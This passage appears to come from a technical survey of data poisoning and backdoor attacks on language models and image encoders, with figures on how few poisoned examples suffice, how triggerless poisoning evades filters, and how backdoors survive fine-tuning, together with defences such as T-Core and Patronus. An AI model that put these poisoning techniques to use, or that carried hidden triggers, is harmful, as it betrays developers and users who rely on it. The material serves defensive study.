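In that study, Souly and colleagues mainly poisoned pretraining data, and about 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tested. They also poisoned fine-tuning data and asked whether a developer can dilute the poison by adding clean examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that ended with a specific three-word trigger. Each dataset had three parts: harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The last two parts were always the same size. The model saw each example once.

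The success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples there were. Souly and colleagues summarised the results with the equation

attack success = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*m*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *m* is the number of poisoned examples. Taking logarithms gives

ln(attack success ÷ 0.86) = −0.86^*m* × ln *n*.

The attack is most effective when the right-hand side is close to zero. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the right-hand side by 14%. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only two thirds, because ln *n* rises from 6.9 to 11.5. Between three and four extra poisoned examples therefore offset the effect of the 99,000 added clean ones.

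The table shows how much poison the equation implies for two success rates.

| Training examples | Poison for 50% success | Share of dataset | Poison for 80% success | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 30 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.020% | 34 | 0.034% |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 80 from the first row to the last, while the number of poisoned examples hardly changes. Judging the danger by the share would therefore badly underestimate it for large datasets.

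Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They ran most of the tests on the largest dataset only once because of the cost.

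The equation they fitted to these GPT-3.5 results puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 examples, below the range they report. They also warn that many different equations could fit the same data. The equations are therefore a better guide to how little dataset size matters than to exactly how many examples an attacker needs.

### When clean data helps

Suppose the reserve fine-tunes a language model to answer visitors' questions, and a poacher slips 34 poisoned answers into the collection. On these figures, collecting 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would barely reduce his chance of success. If he instead supplies a fixed share of the answers, a larger collection raises his chance. At 0.1%, he would have one poisoned answer among 1,000, ten among 10,000 and 100 among 100,000. By the equation for Llama, his chance of success would be under 1% in the first case, 11% in the second and 86% in the third.

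The conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi allows for a defence that can withstand a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the dataset, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently isn't such a defence. This is probably because clean examples almost never contain the trigger. They teach the model how to behave without it, which doesn't conflict with what the poison teaches, so adding more of them doesn't correct the backdoor.

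The extra clean examples in the Llama experiment were also all harmless requests. The number of refusals grew only with the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether thousands of extra refusals would have helped.

Clean data weakened the attack much more when it came after the poison. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean examples eventually reduced the attack's success on Llama to almost nothing. Souly and colleagues also took GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success to below 30%. However, they had chosen the examples to counter the behaviour they had planted, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do.

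Clean training before the poison also gave some protection. Twenty poisoned examples could succeed at the start of fine-tuning but did not work well at the end, where 100 did. The attack also needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that earlier training can make a language model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it, but suggest that the clean examples move the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

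The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time from 20 to 90. A developer worried about rare triggers would do better to lower the learning rate than to add clean data, provided the model still learns its task.

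### Poison that survives filtering

Developers can also filter their data before training. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested an attack that makes poisoned data very hard to filter out. The attacker instructs a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions, then removes every answer that visibly refers to the target. Another model fine-tuned on the remaining answers, which look ordinary, comes to favour the same target.

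Subliminal learning, an earlier effect of this kind, largely failed when the teacher and the student were different models. This attack worked across models from different developers, but unevenly. When the target was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourite president, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6% for Gemma-4-12B. Versions of all three models trained on clean data never named him.

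Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that change or filter the training data, including one that just removed a random 10% of it for comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after three of these defences. For the middle column, another language model read a full description of the attack, including the target, and removed answers it judged suspicious.

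| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. The informed judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only one of the four attacks on GPT-4.1 mini.

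Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the figure for Stalin by three quarters on GPT-4.1 and the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% on GPT-4.1 mini, but it didn't reliably stop the attack.

Asking the finished model about its preferences worked better than filtering. A judge found something odd in every test of a model with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

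Larger models were again more vulnerable. Draganov and colleagues poisoned three sizes of Gemma 3 to favour each of 30 public figures. On average, the share of answers naming the figure rose by about 7 percentage points for the model with 4 billion weights, 9 for the one with 12 billion and 14 for the one with 27 billion.

One suggested explanation is that models learn similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining, so a student model can respond to hints that a human reader would miss. Consistent with this, the attack worked better with open-ended questions, which give the teacher model more choice of words. If this explanation is right, pretraining supplies the associations that the attack exploits, and a network without them might not respond to the hints at all. But nobody has yet identified which features of the text carry the preference.

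Mixing in trusted data weakened this attack. Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture for Gemma 3 and found that 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 with 6,000. Doubling the number of poisoned answers made little difference when their share stayed at 40%, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

The two results may be compatible. This version of the attack has no trigger, so clean answers to everyday questions counteract the preference that the poisoned ones teach. The main tests of Phantom Transfer also used datasets made up entirely of poison, while the backdoors needed only dozens of poisoned examples. A developer who downloads a whole dataset from one stranger could therefore reduce the risk from the triggerless attack by adding trusted data from elsewhere, but that data would do little against a rare trigger.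 The evidence for mixing is also more limited, since it comes from one student model and one target.

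## What happens when the pretrained model itself is poisoned?

Everyone who adapts a poisoned pretrained model can inherit its fault, even if their own data is clean. The fault is there before developers collect any downstream data, so they can't avoid it by rejecting untrusted datasets. Certificates for downstream data don't cover this case, because they assume a clean encoder.

### How one fault reaches many models

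The attacker doesn't need to know what each user will do with the model. Suppose a poisoned extractor gives every picture with a yellow tag almost the same features *v*. The reserve trains a head on clean pictures, and the head has to give *v* some label. If that label is "deer", the model labels every tagged animal a deer. An aquarium that uses the same extractor to sort fish would likewise get one fixed label for every tagged fish. The attacker doesn't control the label, but he can plant several triggers, each with its own features, and hope that one leads to a useful label.

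In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors of this kind in BERT. In one backdoored model, texts with a trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0.08 to clean texts. In a clean BERT, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97. They then fine-tuned poisoned models for different tasks. The table shows how often the triggers from two published attacks, NeuBA and POR, worked afterwards. The clean model's figures come from ordinary mistakes that count as successful attacks.

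| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8.0% | 75.9% | 99.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.7% |
| Offensive posts | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 34.8% | 91.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1% | 23.8% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary texts was never more than 1 point below the clean model's, so none of these users would have noticed a problem. Fine-tuning did weaken some backdoors. NeuBA had almost no effect on IMDB reviews, although it worked on three quarters of the shorter reviews in SST-2.

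### Altered weights or poisoned text

Both attacks on BERT require control of the weights, so the attacker must be the developer or someone who uploads an altered copy. Either can train the model to respond to the trigger and behave normally otherwise, and can test it before release. But the attack affects only people who download the poisoned file.

To poison pretraining data, an attacker only has to put text or pictures where a developer will collect them. The attacker doesn't choose the training method or see the result, and the poisoned material is a tiny part of the data. But the attack may put a backdoor in a model that users have little reason to suspect, because it comes from a reputable developer.

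### Poisoning a thousandth of the pretraining text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an attacker could affect a finished chatbot. They trained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens, scattered at random.

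The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot. They used the chat formats of five existing models, none of which the finished chatbots would use. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on clean data in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation taught them to favour the better of two answers.

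| Attacker's goal | Needs a trigger? | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: the model writes gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction: the model repeats its private instructions | Yes | Persisted, and in all but the smallest model leaked more than a handwritten extraction attack on a clean model |
| Jailbreaking: the model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No increase in unsafe answers |
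| Belief manipulation: the model favours a product or a false fact | No | Persisted, as a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

"Persisted" means that the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a weaker claim than that the attack worked reliably. For belief manipulation, the researchers measured which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, using questions that were not in its training data.

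Jailbreaking had already failed before safety training, because it requires a coherent answer to a harmful request, which the models couldn't produce reliably. They had learned from only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, so a more capable model might learn the behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiments of the previous section, a few dozen examples were enough to plant a similar backdoor in a finished chatbot.

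Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poisoned share for the denial-of-service attack by a factor of ten at a time. The attack persisted even at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

Controlling 0.1% of the text may be realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the collection the researchers sampled, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for its regular public copies. By these figures, an attacker could alter nearly 0.3% of the collection. A filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish, but the documents for context extraction and belief manipulation are ordinary English.

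Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated two of the attacks, denial of service and context extraction, on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, and they found that interactions between the experiments were negligible. The poisoning experiment altered 235 million of the tokens, about 0.11%. They report that both attacks worked again. In the context-extraction test, the model repeated a much larger share of its prompts when the trigger was present. The replication makes it less likely that the original result depended on one particular training run, though both teams used OLMo models.

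### Two hundred and fifty documents

All five model sizes in the original experiment were trained on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed share of it would need to produce more poisoned text as models grew. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing both model size and dataset size.

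The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

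The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The two studies agree reasonably well when the poison is measured in tokens. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest share that clearly worked was 0.001%, or a million tokens, and the next share down was 100,000 tokens. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed and only Zhang and colleagues included the two later stages of training. But it suggests that an attacker who wants the model to produce gibberish needs between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens, even when the developer collects hundreds of billions of tokens.

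The models in the second study were unfinished chatbots, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents would leave a backdoor that survives realistic safety training.

### When clean training removes a backdoor

Researchers have tested whether more pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor. They took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked almost every time. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

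How fast the backdoor's success rate fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier training. With one method, the rate dropped faster at first than with another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. A backdoor that works perfectly on the day of release can therefore be fragile or durable, and a user can't tell which from its success rate at that point.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, studied a backdoor that was much easier to remove. They fine-tuned pretrained language models so that a trigger word would force a chosen answer in tasks such as judging film reviews. Further training on clean, general text removed the backdoor in as few as 500 steps, however long the attacker had trained it. Pretraining these models had taken 400,000 steps.

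The table gives their results for film reviews with GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights.

| Model | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 83% |
| With the backdoor | 97% | 93% |
| After clean training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After clean training on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| After clean training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

Kandpal and colleagues describe the three results as similar, but training on Wikipedia left more than a third of the attack in place and made the model worse than the original. The accuracy column may also help explain why the backdoor was so easy to remove. The attacker's training had improved the model's performance on reviews by 10 points, and clean training undid much of that improvement along with the backdoor. Both came from a short period of fine-tuning that deliberately kept the weights close to their original values. A backdoor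 that a model acquires gradually during pretraining may be harder to remove.

### A backdoor that clean training switches on

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can release an image encoder whose backdoor is almost inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean images.

In one test, the user adapted a ResNet-50 to classify satellite images into 45 categories, and the attacker wanted triggered images labelled "parking lot". The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, when accuracy on normal images was 93%. The user had trained every layer, which tends to disable older hidden backdoors. Full training cut one such backdoor's success rate from 99% to zero.

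The backdoor also survived when the user's pictures came from a different collection of satellite images than the attacker's. The trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of images that didn't show parking lots with a ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2. In a single run with LoRA on a smaller network and a different task, the attack succeeded 55% of the time, so full fine-tuning isn't necessary to activate the backdoor.

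The attacker has to guess the user's task. In one test, a backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers changed only 0.04% of the answers after the user fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, even though both tasks involve the same ten digits. A poacher who knows that the reserve sorts foxes and deer could prepare a backdoor for that task, but an attacker who wants one file to work for everybody could not prepare for every task. The backdoor can also disappear if the user's own data includes most of the pictures that the attacker altered, with their correct labels.

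### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Clean data may contain no information about the trigger. In the earlier example with two weights, *a* for the animal and *b* for the yellow tag, a tagged fox scores *b* − *a*, and a positive score means "deer". Suppose the reserve downloads this classifier with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. A tagged fox scores 2, so the classifier labels it a deer.

The reserve now trains on clean pictures. None of them has a tag, so they never change *b*, but they do raise *a*, because a larger *a* makes the classifier more confident in its correct answers. With a learning rate of 1, *a* passes 3 after 19 steps. This outweighs the backdoor without erasing it, and the classifier again labels the tagged fox as a fox. With a stronger backdoor, where *b* is 6, this would have taken about 400 steps.

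In a real network, the same weights help to recognise both foxes and tags, so training on foxes can damage the backdoor by accident. This probably happened in the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues. But if the backdoor relies on features that the user's task needs, fine-tuning will preserve those features, and an attacker who knows the task can plan for this.

Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends first on whether later training changes the weights that carry it. A frozen extractor keeps its backdoor indefinitely. Survival also depends on the later data. A few tagged foxes labelled "fox" would lower *b* directly, just as German questions with English answers quickly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the previous section. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't choose such examples and has to rely on longer training, a higher learning rate or luck. Longer training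 and a higher learning rate also move the model further from the pretrained weights it was downloaded for.

### When the dataset is suspect as well

Both the extractor and the pictures the reserve collected may be poisoned. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues look for a defence that works wherever the poison is, for users who lack the resources to train the whole network.

Many methods for finding poisoned pictures don't work well when the encoder is frozen. Some look for the separate cluster that poisoned pictures form when the whole network is trained on their labels. With a frozen encoder, training can only recombine existing features, so the poisoned pictures stay mixed in with the clean ones.

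Confusion training, another method, trains the network on wrong labels for some trusted pictures so that it unlearns the real task and keeps only the backdoor. The pictures it still classifies as labelled should then be the poisoned ones. But a small head on a good encoder can't unlearn the real task completely, and the network still classifies many clean pictures as labelled too.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a clean encoder and a trainable head. They poisoned one fifth of the images in the attacker's chosen class. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found, and how often the attack worked after the user removed the suspected images and retrained.

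| Method | Small patch: poison found | Small patch: attack success | Blended picture: poison found | Blended picture: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% | – | 89.1% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 76.0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Spectral | 49.8% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 39.2% |
| Confusion training | 0% | 92.2% | 0% | 89.1% |
| ASSET | 32.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 87.1% |

Confusion training and ASSET did this badly even when given 1,000 trusted pictures. The Spectral method, which reduced the attacks most, also threw out about 37% of the clean pictures.

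Another group of defences relies on networks learning poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. With a clean encoder and a trainable head, the network learned the patch at about the same pace as the real task, and the blended pattern more slowly. One such defence flagged 392 traffic signs as the most suspicious. None was poisoned, and unlearning them cut accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%.

### Building up from what looks clean

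Zhang and colleagues therefore look for clean material instead of poison. Their method, T-Core, has four stages:

1. It picks the most typical 1% of pictures in each class. These belong to the largest cluster at every layer examined, and keep the same close neighbours from layer to layer.
2. It uses a version of confusion training to add more pictures. After the head has learned wrong labels for the trusted pictures, the pictures that it now gets most wrong are almost always clean. T-Core adds these until it trusts 10% of the dataset.
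3. It deliberately damages the encoder's performance by changing only its normalisation layers, then checks which channels (groups of weights that each detect one feature) help to restore performance on the trusted pictures. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest to random values.
4. It trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted pictures, and gradually adds pictures that the improving model finds credible, up to 90% of the dataset.

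The first stage matters most, because a mistake there would spread to all the others. The initial selection was completely clean in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and amount of poison. Most of the failures involved photographs of house numbers, which often contain stray digits. The stage relies on clean pictures outnumbering poisoned ones in each class, and it was tested with up to 30% poison. An attacker who supplied most of the reserve's fox pictures could make his own look typical.

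Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets. They report that none of 14 existing defences matched it, either as a whole or in any one stage. However, their basic scenario for dataset poisoning assumes that the attacker doesn't know the encoder, an unrealistic assumption when the encoder is public and popular.

### Searching for the trigger

Patronus looks for the trigger itself. Earlier defences for language models examined a model's output features, but fine-tuning changes those features while the trigger words stay the same. Patronus therefore tries different words in clean texts and searches for any that make the features of unrelated texts similar to each other and different from those of the original texts.

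Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored models, and it missed only one. Finding a single trigger was enough to identify a model as poisoned, but finding all the triggers was harder. With five rounds of searching, Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which a model may split into several tokens.

The user can then block inputs that contain the triggers, or fine-tune the model on correctly labelled texts that contain them. The second method gives the model the counterexamples that ordinary clean data lacks. For the POR attack, this fine-tuning brought the attack success rate on all six tasks in the first table to within 5 percentage points of the clean model's. For news topics, the rate fell from 91.4% to 1.4%. The method worked even though Patronus did not find every trigger, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to similar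 features that the triggers share.

The search covers words, so it may miss a trigger that is a grammatical structure or a style of writing, like some of the triggers that survived restricted fine-tuning. It also requires access to the model's weights.

### What a user can check

The simplest precaution is to get the model from its original developer and compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. This detects copies that someone else has altered, but it can't detect poisoning if the developer trained the model on poisoned data without knowing it, because the published checksum will match the poisoned file.

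Tests on ordinary examples miss nearly every backdoor, and the success of scanners that search for triggers depends heavily on the attack. Jin and colleagues ran two of these scanners, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, on five ResNet-50 encoders with their hidden backdoor. Neither flagged any of them before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Neural Cleanse flagged one, but it didn't list the right class among the most suspicious. CLIP-Inspector, a scanner designed for CLIP that works only on CLIP models, detected all five poisoned models it was tested on and reduced the attack's success to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on clean pictures.

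Further training can also undo a repair that appeared to work. When Jin and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and removed the neurons that were inactive on clean pictures, attack success fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning on clean pictures raised accuracy to 92%, but it also raised attack success to 48%. Another method, MIMIC, reduced attack success to below 4%, and further fine-tuning raised it to as much as 47%. The reserve should therefore scan the model again after the last round of training, even if it passed the first time.

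People who use a model through an online service can't scan or retrain it. They can only change the prompt, and improving it may strengthen a backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that prompts that made a backdoored model more accurate also tended to make the backdoor more reliable. In their 6-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of the 12 prompts that the attacker hadn't used in training. The backdoor weakened when the prompt included correctly answered examples containing the trigger, but a user would have to know the trigger to write them.

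Belief manipulation is even harder to look for because it has no trigger. A model that has learned to favour one brand of printer does so for everyone who asks about printers, but a user with no reason to compare printer brands will never see the bias.
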